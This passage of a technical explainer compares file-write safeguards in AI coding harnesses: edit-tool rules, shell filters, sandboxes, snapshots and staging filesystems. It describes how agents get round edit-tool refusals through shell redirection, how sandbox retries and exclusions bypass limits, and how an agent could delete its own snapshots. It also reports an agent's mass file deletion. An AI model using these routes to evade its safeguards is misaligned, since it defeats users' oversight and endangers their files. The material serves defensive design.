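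The fourth step is easy to get wrong, because a path can start leading to a different place between the check and the write. Suppose the harness checks `build/report.txt` and finds that `build` is an ordinary folder in Ana's project. Before the harness writes, a build script that is still running replaces `build` with a link to a folder in `shop-live`. The harness then opens `build/report.txt` by name, follows the new link and writes to the live site.

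A harness can avoid this by opening the folder once, checking the folder it has opened, and creating the file through it without looking up the folder's name again. On Linux, the `openat2` system call can also reject any path that leads outside a given folder, which leaves no gap between the check and the opening. In an atomic write, the temporary file and the final rename must both use the folder that passed the check.

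The gap can also last for a whole session. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes a sandbox runtime that can enclose all of Claude Code and protects certain project files, such as git hooks. On macOS, the runtime checks these rules at every write. On Linux, it builds the list of protected files once, at launch, so the list does not cover a repository the agent creates later.

### Three layers in six harnesses

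Zhong and colleagues compared the safeguards of six harnesses. The table gives their findings, along with later changes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Cursor and Microsoft have documented.

| Harness | Edit tool, inside the project | Edit tool, outside the project | Default rules on shell commands | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks | About 150 | Off by default |
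| Codex | Allows | Asks | 120 | On by default |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | 10 | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Refuses | 75 | Off by default |
| Cursor | Allows | Asks, if the user has external-file protection on | None, but a model reviews commands that cannot use the sandbox | On in the recommended mode |
| Copilot in VS Code | Asks | Refuses | 122 | Optional, still in preview |

Two of these products have changed since the study. Zhong and colleagues found that Cursor's edit tool could write anywhere on the machine except to locations on a blocklist. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, a protection now stops the agent from automatically changing files outside the workspace. The study also found that Codex refused all edits outside the project, but according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex asks the user.

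Rules on the edit tool are the most exact of the three layers, because the harness has both the path and the new text before anything changes. But they have no effect on shell commands. In several of the 290 reports, the harness refused a write through its edit tool, but the agent could still make the same change by redirecting a shell command's output into the file.

Filters on shell commands compare the command's text with a list of patterns. To prevent deletion, a filter has to recognise `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and many other ways to delete a file. It also has to split up commands the model has chained together. Copilot in VS Code approves a chained command automatically only if every part matches an allow rule, but it parses zsh and fish commands with bash's grammar and can misread them. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* calls this kind of approval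 "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

Users can accidentally widen a filter when they approve commands. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asks Codex to replace one word in a file just outside the project. Codex shows a long shell script and asks whether to run it. The user approves it and tells Codex not to ask again about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. The user meant to allow one small edit, but the new rule allows `sed -i` on any file the agent can reach.

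A sandbox limits what a running program can do, regardless of the text of the command that started it. If `make install` starts a script that tries to write to `shop-live`, the write fails, even though the command doesn't mention that folder. But a sandbox doesn't check whether a change to an allowed file is a good one.

### Some models need only the shell

Rules on edit tools provide less protection when agents write more through the shell. An experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests that some models have little need for edit tools. The researchers gave four models either a full set of tools for reading, searching and editing files, or only a shell. They tested the models on 500 real bug reports from SWE-Bench Verified and 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1.

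| Model | Benchmark | Solved with all tools | Solved with the shell only | Cost per task, all tools | Cost per task, shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | SWE-Bench | 25.2% | 10.2% | $0.09 | $0.03 |
| | Terminal-Bench | 13.5% | 3.4% | $0.14 | $0.02 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | SWE-Bench | 44.0% | 42.4% | $0.34 | $0.35 |
| | Terminal-Bench | 28.1% | 23.6% | $0.28 | $0.41 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | SWE-Bench | 65.8% | 69.4% | $2.33 | $1.11 |
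| | Terminal-Bench | 44.9% | 50.6% | $2.43 | $1.70 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | SWE-Bench | 68.6% | 45.4% | $3.14 | $1.72 |
| | Terminal-Bench | 37.1% | 43.8% | $2.22 | $2.75 |

The largest Nemotron model solved more tasks with only the shell and cost about half as much on SWE-Bench. It made 32% fewer tool calls there, probably because it combined several operations in one command. The smallest model did much worse and kept calling tools that no longer existed, which ended 66% of its Terminal-Bench runs. Mistral's model did somewhat better on Terminal-Bench but worse on SWE-Bench, where about a third of its shell-only runs ended without any edit.

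The evidence that models fluent in the shell save money when it is their only tool comes mainly from one model. Using only the shell cost more for the mid-sized Nemotron model on both benchmarks and for Mistral's model on Terminal-Bench. Each model attempted each task once per condition, and on Terminal-Bench only the smallest model's result was statistically significant. But the commercial models in products such as Claude Code and Codex are probably at least as fluent in the shell as the largest Nemotron, so their developers have an incentive to drop the edit tools.

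Dropping them would also remove the gates built into them, as it did in this experiment. The experiment measured success and cost but not damage to files, so it doesn't show how much damage those gates prevent.

A model may use the shell even when it has edit tools. With all tools available, Mistral's model sent 71.9% of its workspace actions through the shell on Terminal-Bench and 40.4% on SWE-Bench. A limit on where an agent can write therefore has to cover every program the agent starts, and only the operating system can enforce that.

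### How a sandbox confines writes

Every program relies on the operating system to open, change or delete files. A sandbox makes the operating system refuse some of these operations. The same limits apply to any program that a sandboxed program starts, so an agent can't avoid them by switching from `sed` to Python.

| Mechanism | How it limits writes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt (macOS) | The operating system compares each file operation with a profile of allowed and denied paths. | Apple deprecated it in 2016, though Chrome still uses it. |
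| Landlock (Linux) | A process gives up its access to chosen paths, and the programs it starts inherit the limits. | A running process cannot regain access. |
| Bubblewrap (Linux) | The program gets its own view of the filesystem, in which most folders are read-only or missing. | Showing it another folder means restarting the sandbox. |
| Container | The program has its own set of files, plus any folders the user shares with it. | It shares the core of the host's operating system, and on a Mac it runs only Linux programs. |
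| Virtual machine | The program runs on a separate operating system. | It starts slowly and uses a lot of memory. |

On Linux, harnesses often combine Landlock or Bubblewrap with seccomp, which blocks chosen system calls. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland explain in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* why Cursor chose Seatbelt for the Mac. Containers could not run Mac programs, virtual machines were too slow and heavy, and Apple's newer App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run. Signing them would also have let programs written by the agent inherit the trust macOS gives Cursor.

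Most harnesses use similar default limits. A sandboxed command in Claude Code can write to the folder where the session started, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. Codex allows writes to the workspace and temporary folders, and it turns off network access. These limits would have protected everything in Guillemot's home directory outside the workspace from the deletion script.

Limits on reading are looser than limits on writing. By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords, unless the user lists them as private. Cursor's default is similar, but since October 2026 users can require approval for reads outside the workspace. A program that can read a secret and reach the network can leak it without writing anything to disk, so Anthropic's *Sandboxing* recommends limiting access to both files and the network.

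Sandbox support is weaker on Windows. Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox on Windows unless the user installs WSL2, a Linux system that runs inside Windows. Cursor also relied on WSL2 when Betts and colleagues wrote, because the existing Windows sandboxes suited browsers better than programming tools. Codex has its own sandbox for Windows, and in June GitHub (2026) included Windows in the preview of its Copilot sandbox.

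A sandbox may also cover less of the harness than users expect. Claude Code's sandbox applies only to shell commands. Its edit tool, hooks and connected external tool servers run outside it. To put everything inside one boundary, the user has to run Claude Code itself in the sandbox runtime, in a container or in a virtual machine.

### The project itself stays exposed

An agent needs write access to the project to do its work, so the usual sandbox does not stop it from breaking or deleting the project's files. In Zhong and colleagues' study, limiting writes to the project could have stopped at most 29% of the harms with a known location, because only that share affected system files or the user's other files outside the project.

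OpenAI's default settings for Codex partly account for this. When a user opens a folder with version control, Codex recommends letting the agent write. For a folder without it, Codex recommends read-only access, since the user may have no earlier version to restore.

Version control helps only if its history survives. The September deletion destroyed most of the stored contents in the project's `.git` folder, which sat next to the files it was meant to protect. Codex makes `.git` read-only in its sandbox, so a sandboxed script could not have done this. But committing also writes to `.git`, so the agent has to leave the sandbox to commit. Claude Code protects only git's hooks and configuration, so the agent can commit but can also delete the history.

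Turning on a sandbox can remove a safeguard inside the project. In Manual mode, Claude Code normally asks before each edit. But by default, its sandbox approves most sandboxed commands automatically, even in Manual mode. The agent can then use `sed` to change a project file without the approval that its edit tool would need. Anthropic documents this, and users who want to approve every change can choose the sandbox's regular permissions mode instead.

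### Leaving the sandbox

Ordinary work often needs something outside the boundary. The 290 reports include cases of sandboxes blocking test suites, builds and access to graphics processors. Claude Code's sandbox can't run Docker, and most database programs can't connect from inside it. Harnesses therefore provide ways to work outside the boundary.

When a sandboxed command fails in Claude Code, the model may retry it outside the sandbox. In Manual mode, the user has to approve the retry unless an allow rule matches the command, in which case it runs without a prompt. A user who wrote the rule to avoid prompts about sandboxed runs may not expect this. Users and administrators can turn off these retries.

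Claude Code also runs commands without a sandbox if the sandbox fails to start, for example because Bubblewrap is missing. The setting `failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit instead, and anyone who relies on the sandbox should enable this setting.

Users can permanently exclude particular commands from the sandbox, which is safest for a tool that does one narrow job. If the exclusion covers a script inside the project, the agent can edit the script and then run it with the user's full access. Before excluding a tool, Anthropic recommends trying to keep it sandboxed and give it access to the one extra folder it needs.

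Requests to leave the sandbox also contribute to approval fatigue, in which people no longer read prompts because there are so many. Betts and colleagues report that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and each remaining stop would be more likely to matter. Cursor has not published a comparable figure for damaged files.

Several vendors now have a second model review some requests. Cursor's reviewer can read a script before deciding whether to let the agent run it, so it has more information than a user who sees only the command. The reviewer in Codex refuses any action it rates as a critical risk, and if the review itself fails, the action does not run. Cursor and Microsoft warn that their reviewing models can make mistakes. A reviewer predicts what a command will do, so it can reduce the number of approval prompts but can't replace a boundary that holds when the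 prediction is wrong.

A separate git worktree separates code changes, but it does not limit what commands can reach either, as Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* explains. Even so, Copilot sessions in a separate worktree run every tool without asking for approval.

### The checks need a sandbox too

Testing a candidate change runs code that nobody has accepted yet. UT Austin's course slides, *Coding agent fundamentals*, show a harness starting the test runner, linter and type checker as separate processes with ordinary permissions. Without a sandbox, a test can therefore delete anything the user can delete.

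Some harnesses, such as PYTHALAB-MERA, limit which commands the checks may run and for how long. The time limit keeps a stuck test from running forever, but neither limit restricts what the test writes. If the allowed command is `pytest`, it runs whatever code the candidate contains. Python executes a file's top-level code when another file imports it, so a faulty candidate can do damage before the first test begins.

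A timeout is also too slow to prevent a deletion. The September script deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, or about 470 per second. At that rate, it would have deleted about 4,700 files before a ten-second limit stopped it.

Automatic checks may run outside the sandbox even when the user has turned it on. Claude Code's hooks run with the user's full access, so a hook that runs the tests also runs the candidate code outside the sandbox. Language servers also run outside it, and some execute project code. A user can run the test command through Anthropic's sandbox runtime or run all of Claude Code inside it.

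When the agent checks before writing, the checks should be able to write only to the staged copy and a temporary folder. The real project should be read-only or hidden from them. The harness then writes the accepted candidate to the target file from outside the sandbox. This setup enforces one of the five conditions for write-time safety, that checks must not alter the target. It covers any program the tests start, except where the copy contains hard links to the real files.

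The tests may need a database, but a sandboxed command in Claude Code on Linux can't reach one running elsewhere on the machine. It is better for the test command to start its own temporary database inside the sandbox, which Claude Code allows. This database starts empty, so nothing of value is lost if a test destroys it. Running the tests outside the sandbox is easier, but it gives the candidate access to the user's real databases and files.

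Path limits do not restrict how much a program writes, so a faulty test could still fill the disk from inside a permitted folder. A limit on disk space would prevent this. Credentials need separate protection because generated code can use any that are available in its environment, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox security*. Credentials that work only on test data are a sensible substitute for real ones.

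### Files that other programs trust

In July 2026, security researchers reported that programs outside the sandbox may later trust files an agent wrote inside its workspace, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. The usual defence is to keep configuration and hook files read-only for the agent, even where the rest of the project is writable.

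Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to its own settings, git's hooks and configuration, editor settings and the files a shell runs when it starts. A user can't exempt one of these files without turning off all the sandbox's file limits. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* lists similar protections, which user settings can't override. Codex protects its own settings folder and `.git`. In a worktree, where `.git` is a small file pointing to the real git folder, Codex protects that folder too.

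In the code editor Zed, the agent can ask the user for permission to write outside the project, but not to write to `.git`, because git's hooks run outside the sandbox. This also protects against approval fatigue, since the user never gets a `.git` request to approve carelessly.

Protecting these files sometimes interrupts legitimate work. If a new version of a project changes the editor settings, a sandboxed `git merge` may fail because it can't replace the old ones. The user then has to run the merge outside the sandbox, preferably after reading those changes.

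A list of protected files also can't include the program the agent is working on, which the user will eventually run. If the agent has worked unattended, the user should read its changes before running the program with full access, or first run it in the sandbox that the tests used.

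## Is undoing a bad write as good as preventing it?

A sandbox usually leaves the whole project writable, so the project's files need another safeguard. The most common one is a snapshot, a saved copy that the user or the harness can restore after a bad write to return every file in it to its earlier state. But this rollback happens only if a person or program detects the damage, and it can't reverse what other programs did with the bad version in the meantime.

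### The case for acting first

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for letting a model act and checking the result afterwards, which they call post-facto validation. People struggle to predict what code will do by reading it, but can often judge the result easily. The researchers compare this to baking, where tasting the cake is probably better than checking the recipe, but they concede that for an audit report, checking the process may be better.

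Acting before checking is risky, so the design adds two protections. Undo reverses an action where possible. Damage confinement limits actions that can't be undone, for example by letting the model read email but not send it.

For files, GoEX offers two kinds of undo. In the first, the model proposes a command and another to reverse it. GoEX tries both on a copy of the directory inside a container and compares the contents before and after, though for some operations it compares only the file names. In the second, git saves a version before the action and restores it on request. Git is more dependable, but it tracks only the directory that holds the repository, so GoEX confines the model's file operations to that directory. The paper describes a design and does not measure how often either kind of undo works.

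The cake argument is a good reason to run code instead of only reading it, but a weaker reason to run it on the real files, because a test in a separate copy also produces a result to inspect. Patil and colleagues reply that some tasks have to change the user's own environment, such as the state of the operating system, and that isolating the code in a container makes this harder.

A better argument for snapshots is that they work even when nobody anticipated the fault. If a change passes every test on Monday and turns out on Friday to have broken the invoices, the checks have missed the fault, but a snapshot from before the change can still restore the files. A snapshot can also restore files that a shell command deleted, even though there was no candidate to check, provided the harness took the snapshot before the command ran.

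### A copy before every risky command

Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, tested a simple harness that takes such snapshots automatically. It handles each command as follows:

1. A policy engine sorts the command into one of three classes. The harness runs safe commands, such as `ls` and `git status`, immediately. It refuses unsafe ones, such as `rm -rf /`. Uncertain commands, such as `pip install` and `sed -i`, go through the remaining steps.
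2. The harness copies the project directory.
3. The harness runs the command.
4. If the command returns a non-zero exit code, the usual sign of an error, the harness restores the copy. If the code is zero, it keeps the changes and discards the copy.

Yan ran 20 trials in each of four categories. The harness ran every read-only command, blocked every blacklisted one, restored the files after every failure and kept every valid change. These 80 successes show that the mechanism works, but they come from only ten scenarios. Even 20 independent successes in a category would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

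In a 250 MB project, the harness added 1.82 seconds to a `pip install`, raising the time from 4.69 seconds to 6.51. That is an increase of about 39%, though Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%. The number of seconds is more useful than the percentage because most of the extra time went on copying the project for the snapshot, and so depends on the project's size. At the same rate, the harness would add about 36 seconds to every uncertain command in a 5 GB project. Yan suggests that the snapshots built into the ZFS filesystem could be faster.

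The rule for restoring is a more serious weakness because it relies on the exit code, which shows whether a program ran into an error but not whether the user wanted what it did. The table applies Yan's rule to five commands, assuming that the policy engine classes each as uncertain.

| Command | Exit code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `pip install` stops halfway because of a version conflict | Not zero | Harness restores the project, as it should. |
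| `find . -name "*.py" -delete` removes all the Python code | Zero | Harness keeps the deletion and discards the only copy. |
| `sed -i` changes the right word in the wrong files | Zero | Harness keeps the wrong edits. |
| One command edits a file and then runs the tests, which fail | Not zero | Harness restores the project, including the edit. |
| The same command, with the test output piped through `tail` to shorten it | Zero | Harness keeps the faulty edit. |

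In the last row, bash by default returns the exit code of `tail`, which succeeded, instead of the tests' exit code. The September cleanup script also ran to completion, so this rule would probably have kept its deletions. Keeping each snapshot for a few days, instead of discarding it when the command succeeds, would protect against all three bad outcomes in the table but would use some disk space.

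### Rollback in two milliseconds

Copying the whole project is wasteful when a command changes only a few files. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox that saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint. It stores the files in layers, and the agent writes to the top one. A checkpoint freezes the top layer and adds an empty one above it. A rollback switches back to an earlier set of layers, so it takes about the same time however large the project is.

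DeltaBox also saves the memory of running processes. If a development server has loaded a broken `settings.json` and the user restores the file, the server keeps the broken settings in memory until it reloads the file. To avoid this kind of mismatch, DeltaBox keeps a frozen copy of the agent's process with each checkpoint and restores the files and the process together.

The researchers compared DeltaBox with other methods on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using an agent that explores several solutions and often returns to an earlier state.

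| Method | Average checkpoint | Average restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| E2B, which saves a whole virtual machine | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox, which also saves a whole virtual machine | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| Copying the files and rerunning the agent's earlier commands | 313 ms, once per run | 14,221 ms |

DeltaBox does its checkpoint work while the agent waits for the model's next reply, so the agent loses no time. If DeltaBox has dropped the frozen process to save memory, a restore takes 9.29 milliseconds. Saving and restoring took 1–2% of total running time with DeltaBox and 39–51% with the comparison systems.

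These times apply to a Linux virtual machine with a special kernel module. DeltaBox covers only the files in the task's repository and undoes nothing on remote machines. It also doesn't decide when to roll back. A search algorithm made that decision in the experiments, but in an ordinary session the user or the model has to detect that something is wrong.

Fast rollback is just as useful when an agent checks before writing. Dong and colleagues take a checkpoint before running tests and restore it afterwards to remove any files the tests leave behind. Since this happens in a virtual machine, a harness could let the agent write and undo freely there and copy only an accepted result to the user's files.

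### Checkpoints in everyday agents

Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor all have checkpoints, but the checkpoints save different things. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reports that Cursor is now called Grok Build and keeps its agent harness. The documentation and user reports below still use the old name.

| Product | What it saves | When | Are shell changes covered? |
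|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Files changed by its edit tools | At each user prompt | No |
| Gemini CLI | All project files, the conversation and the pending tool call | Before an approved file-editing tool runs, if the user has turned the feature on | Only if an earlier edit triggered a snapshot |
| Cursor | Files the agent has modified | At each prompt that leads to code changes | Not reliably, judging by user reports |

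Claude Code's checkpoints make it easy to undo a bad edit, but a restore can be incomplete. Suppose the agent changes `invoice.py` with its edit tool and moves `tax.py` to another folder with a shell command. Restoring the code brings back the old `invoice.py` but leaves `tax.py` in the new folder, so the project may not run. Anthropic also warns that a restore skips linked files and most edits by subagents. Claude Code keeps snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents has a similar feature, which tracks changes made through three specific editing tools, according to *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*.

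Gemini CLI saves more. Google's *Checkpointing* describes snapshots stored in a separate git repository in the user's home directory, which leaves the project's own git history unchanged. Restoring a snapshot reverts all the project's files, so it also reverses shell changes made since the snapshot. But the documentation lists only file-editing tools as triggers for a snapshot. Suppose the agent edits a file at 10:00, the user works by hand until 10:40, and the agent then runs a shell command that deletes the folder. The latest snapshot is from 10:00, so the user loses 40 minutes of work. If the agent has used only the shell, there may be no snapshot.

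Snapshots can also be missing or incomplete without the user knowing. Tabnine, whose command-line agent has a very similar feature, warns that checkpointing silently fails if git is not installed. Docker's agent leaves files that git ignores and new files larger than 2 MiB out of its snapshots, so a restore would not bring back an ignored `.env` file or a large new dataset.

Cursor's documentation describes automatic snapshots, called checkpoints, before significant changes, and a reply in the forum thread *Cursor 3* confirms that the current version still makes them. According to an older Cursor page, they track only the agent's changes. In *Lost dozens of files*, a user reports that an agent moved an app's code with a shell command, and that restoring a checkpoint deleted the moved files without returning them to their old location. Another user's report, *Agent wipes files; not recoverable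 through Agent Checkpoints*, describes a change that only git could reverse.

These are individual complaints, and some of the faults may no longer occur. But in a reply to *Clicking undo after agent finishes work deletes the file*, Cursor's forum support acknowledged a related known issue in a February 2026 build, where choosing Undo or Reject could delete the whole file. A rollback is itself a write, so it needs the same care as any other. A harness should at least save the current state before restoring an older one.

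Other products cover more. Cline's *Checkpoints* describes a snapshot every time the agent modifies a file or runs a command, so it also captures changes made through the shell. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes checkpoints that include connected databases as well as files. Cline's claim that with checkpoints "the cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero" is fair for a source file that nothing else has used since the mistake, but for little else.

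### What a rollback leaves behind

Suppose an agent writes faulty checkout code for Ana's shop, and the site runs it for ten minutes before she restores a snapshot. Her files are all correct again, but if the code printed the payment provider's secret key on a public page, the key is still exposed and Ana has to replace it. If the code emailed customers the wrong prices, they still have the emails.

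Restoring files also leaves changes on other machines in place. If the faulty code marked 200 unpaid orders as paid in a database hosted elsewhere, restoring the code does not correct them. Ana needs a compensating action, a new operation that reverses the effect of the old one. In Yan's example, an agent starts a rented cloud server and then fails a later check. Restoring local files would leave the server running, so the harness would have to tell the provider to shut it down. Compensating actions are often imperfect. A refund, for example, returns a customer's money but may not recover the card fee.

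Other people and programs may have built on the bad version. In the earlier price function example, repairing the function left the second agent's invoice page wrong. Rolling back the whole project might also remove the page, but not a copy a colleague had already downloaded.

Rolling back can also destroy good work. If Ana rewrote the shop's returns policy by hand after the snapshot, restoring the whole project erases her new text along with the agent's mistake. Restoring only the files the agent changed would avoid this, unless she and the agent changed the same file.

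Finally, the agent may be able to delete the snapshots. The September deletion damaged the git history in the project's own folder. Gemini CLI keeps its snapshots in the home directory, where a faulty edit to the project can't harm them, but a command that deletes the whole home directory removes the project and its snapshots. In *Restore Checkpoint button missing in local Agent chat despite checkpoints on disk*, a Cursor user whose restore button had disappeared reports that the agent could copy files back from the checkpoint folder. An agent with the user's full access could presumably delete that folder too. Snapshots are safest where the agent can't write, such as outside the sandbox or on another machine.

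### Holding back what cannot be undone

Two research systems deal with effects outside the filesystem by deciding in advance which ones a rollback could reverse. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, sort each effect into one of three main classes:

- Reversible effects, such as a refundable hotel booking, happen immediately. If the task fails, Atomix cancels them, starting with the most recent.
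- Bufferable effects, such as writes to local files, wait until the task commits.
- Irreversible effects, such as emails, also wait. Atomix tells the agent that the email is in a queue and sends it only when the task commits.

The researchers tested this with 500 emails that should not have gone out, because the task had failed, timed out or otherwise been abandoned.

| Method | Emails sent by mistake, out of 500 |
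|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensate afterwards | 400 |
| Return to a checkpoint and try again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email in the wrong class | 300 |

Every method delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older ways of holding back email also made no mistakes once the researchers set them up for it, so the benefit comes from waiting to send, not from anything unique to Atomix. The last row shows how much the results depend on how the developer classifies each tool.

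*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a whole task. It puts the agent's file changes in a shadow copy of the project and holds its messages in an outbox, then validates all of these effects together before committing any of them. In one test, a cleanup command stayed inside the permitted folder but would have deleted far more files than the policy allowed. A rule based on exit codes would have kept the deletions, but Cordon discarded them before they reached the real files.

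An agent without protection caused the harmful effect in all 45 risky workflows. Defences modelled on existing products prevented it in 14, and Cordon prevented it in all 45. The researchers designed these workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon addresses, so Cordon would probably do worse against unfamiliar ones. Cordon can discard local changes in about 4 milliseconds, but after sending a message it can only keep a record for a later audit or correction. Both systems check before doing anything irreversible.

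### The cost per candidate

When a rollback can repair the damage, the choice between the two orders depends partly on time. Let *s* be the extra time to stage one candidate away from the target file. Let *k* be the time to take a snapshot, *p* the share of candidates that the checks reject, *u* the time to restore the snapshot, and *h* the average harm a rejected candidate does before the restore, converted into time. The checks take equally long in either order, so their time cancels out.

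- Checking first costs *s* per candidate.
- Writing first costs *k* + *p*(*u* + *h*) per candidate.

An example needs a value for each term. Two of these come from experiments and two are guesses:

- *k* = 1.8 seconds, roughly what Yan's harness added in a 250 MB project.
- *p* = 6/14, the highest share of rejected candidates consistent with Iscan's results for PYTHALAB-MERA.
- *u* = 2 seconds, a guess that copying the project back takes about as long as copying it out.
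- *h* = 36 seconds, or 1% of an hour, a guess that one rejected candidate in a hundred costs somebody an hour.

Writing first then takes 1.8 + (6/14) × (2 + 36), or about 18 seconds per candidate. Checking first is faster if staging takes less than that. The next table shows the results under different assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Checking first is cheaper if staging takes less than |
|---|---|
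| None | 18 s |
| The checks reject one candidate in ten | 5.6 s |
| Snapshots and restores are as fast as DeltaBox's | 15 s |
| Nothing else uses the files, so *h* = 0 | 2.7 s |
| One rejected candidate in ten costs somebody an hour | 157 s |

Making snapshots almost instant lowers the limit only from 18 to 15 seconds, because most of it comes from the harm done before the restore. Making sure that nothing else uses the files lowers the limit more when the agent writes first. In a disposable virtual machine with DeltaBox's speeds, *h* is close to zero and the limit falls to about 12 milliseconds, so there is little reason to stage each candidate separately.

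Staging times vary widely. Zhao's clones of 1,000 files took far less than the limit of 18 seconds, while Lunnemark reports that copying Cursor's repository took 45 seconds. But one copy can serve several attempts, and spread over three attempts, 45 seconds comes to 15 seconds each, which is within the limit.

A snapshot and a staging copy are both copies of the project from before the change, and they differ only in whether the agent then writes to the original or to the copy. If the same fast method can make either one, *s* is about equal to *k*, and checking first takes less time by *p*(*u* + *h*), whatever the other values are. Writing first can be faster only when the staging copy needs something that a snapshot doesn't, such as installed packages or a second database. Real projects have such needs often enough to keep writing first competitive.

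### When the harm is permanent

The formula treats harm as an average delay, which works for a few minutes of server downtime but works badly for rare, permanent losses. The table extends the original example by giving each rejected candidate a small chance of destroying data that would take 500 hours (1.8 million seconds) to recreate.

| Chance of the loss per rejected candidate | Added to *h* | Checking first is cheaper if staging takes less than |
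|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 18 s | 26 s |
| 1 in 10,000 | 180 s | 95 s |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,800 s | 790 s |

The limit rises thirtyfold from the top row to the bottom. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, and the user reports described earlier can't settle it. An average is also a poor guide for one person, because a developer with a single copy of a thesis project can't spread a rare 500-hour loss over millions of sessions, as a large company can.

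Some harms, such as publishing patients' medical records, can't sensibly be measured in seconds. Under the formula, checking first is better if the loss is large enough, however long the check takes. But checking first doesn't eliminate the risk, because a test that runs the candidate can also publish the records. Limiting what the agent can reach protects against this kind of harm better than either order. If the agent and its tests can access only invented patient records, a faulty candidate has no real ones to publish.

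## Can the filesystem hold changes back until they are approved?

A staging filesystem shows an agent what looks like the real project but saves the agent's changes somewhere else. The agent edits files, runs tests and repairs mistakes in this view, as it does when it writes before checking. The real files change only after the user has reviewed the result, as they do when checking comes first. This works well on Linux and adds little delay. Its main weaknesses are that somebody has to review the changed files, which may number in the thousands, and that a crash while the filesystem is saving an approved change could leave the real files half updated.

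A git worktree also keeps edits away from the real files, but it has a different path and lacks the files git ignores. A staging filesystem can keep every path the same. In the earlier example, a test that emptied `/home/ana/shop/data` by its full path would have emptied the real directory even when it ran in a copy. In a staged view, that path refers to the view's own version of the directory, so the real data is unharmed. The view also includes installed packages and local settings, because any file the agent has not changed comes from the real disk.

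### A writable layer over a read-only base

The simplest way to build such a view is a union filesystem, which shows several directories as one. Linux includes one called OverlayFS. As Brown explains in *Overlay Filesystem*, OverlayFS combines a lower layer, which it does not change, with an upper layer that receives all writes. A program that reads a file gets the upper version if there is one and the lower version otherwise. When a program first opens a lower file for writing, OverlayFS copies the file to the upper layer, and the program changes the copy. To delete a lower file, OverlayFS adds a marker called a whiteout to the upper layer, which hides the file.

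Suppose Ana's project is the lower layer, and an agent rewrites `invoice.py` and deletes `tax.py`. The upper layer then contains the new `invoice.py` and a whiteout for `tax.py`. Ana can undo both changes by deleting the upper layer. To keep them, she needs another program, because OverlayFS has no command to apply the upper layer to the lower one.

Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, describe a tool called `try`, which the user types in front of a command. It runs the command in an OverlayFS view, lists the files the command changed and asks whether to apply the changes. One of their examples is a script, written by a language model, that is supposed to delete the contents of its own folder. When the user starts it from certain places, the folder lookup fails and returns nothing, which turns the delete command into `rm -fr /*`.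 With `try`, the user sees `/home` and `/etc` listed as deleted and can decline the changes. This gives any command a dry run, even if it has no dry-run option of its own.

Five scripts written by ChatGPT took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long under `try` as alone. A dry run of git took about 70 times as long and one of `patch` about 83 times, probably because setting up the view takes far longer than running such short commands. The tool is meant to protect against accidents and isn't designed to contain a malicious program that knows how `try` works.

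### Where layers become expensive

When a program renames a lower file, OverlayFS copies the whole file to the upper layer, gives the copy the new name and leaves a whiteout at the old one. Renaming a 5 GB dataset therefore writes 5 GB to disk, whereas a rename normally writes almost nothing. For a lower folder, OverlayFS by default returns the same error as a move between disks, and tools such as `mv` respond by copying everything in the folder. An optional setting avoids this copying for folders but not for files.

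Repeated snapshots are a bigger problem for agents. The upper layer records the combined effect of all the agent's commands, so a tool can't use it to undo only the last one. To save each step, the tool has to freeze the upper layer and put a new one on top, as DeltaBox does. Lookups then slow down as the stack grows. *TClone* (2026), a system that copies live desktops for agents that use graphical programs, rejects OverlayFS for this reason. Using ordinary OverlayFS mounts, Zhong and colleagues could stack only about 50 snapshots before the list of layers became too long for Linux to accept.

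OverlayFS also restricts the user. Brown warns that if anyone changes the lower layer while the view is in use, the view's behaviour is undefined, although it will not crash. To get predictable results, Ana would have to stop editing her project until the agent had finished.

*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents BranchFS, a filesystem for agents that try several solutions at once. Each attempt gets its own branch, a staged view of the project, and the project itself is read-only while branches exist. When the first branch commits, BranchFS invalidates the others. This avoids merging conflicting edits but discards any good work in the other branches, so BranchFS is better suited to trying several fixes for one bug than to fixing several bugs at once.

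Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds whether the project had 100 files or 10,000, and committing 1 MB of changes took 2.1 milliseconds. BranchFS runs as an ordinary program and needs no administrator rights. But if a symbolic link contains a full path that leads outside the branch, it reaches the real files. A cleanup script that followed such links, as the September script followed junctions, could still delete those files.

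### How YoloFS stages a change

After their study of user reports, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a staging filesystem that avoids copying on renames and stacking layers for snapshots. It covers the whole disk, so it also stages changes to the user's shell settings or the deletion of a home directory. It separates what a file contains from where the file appears, using three structures:

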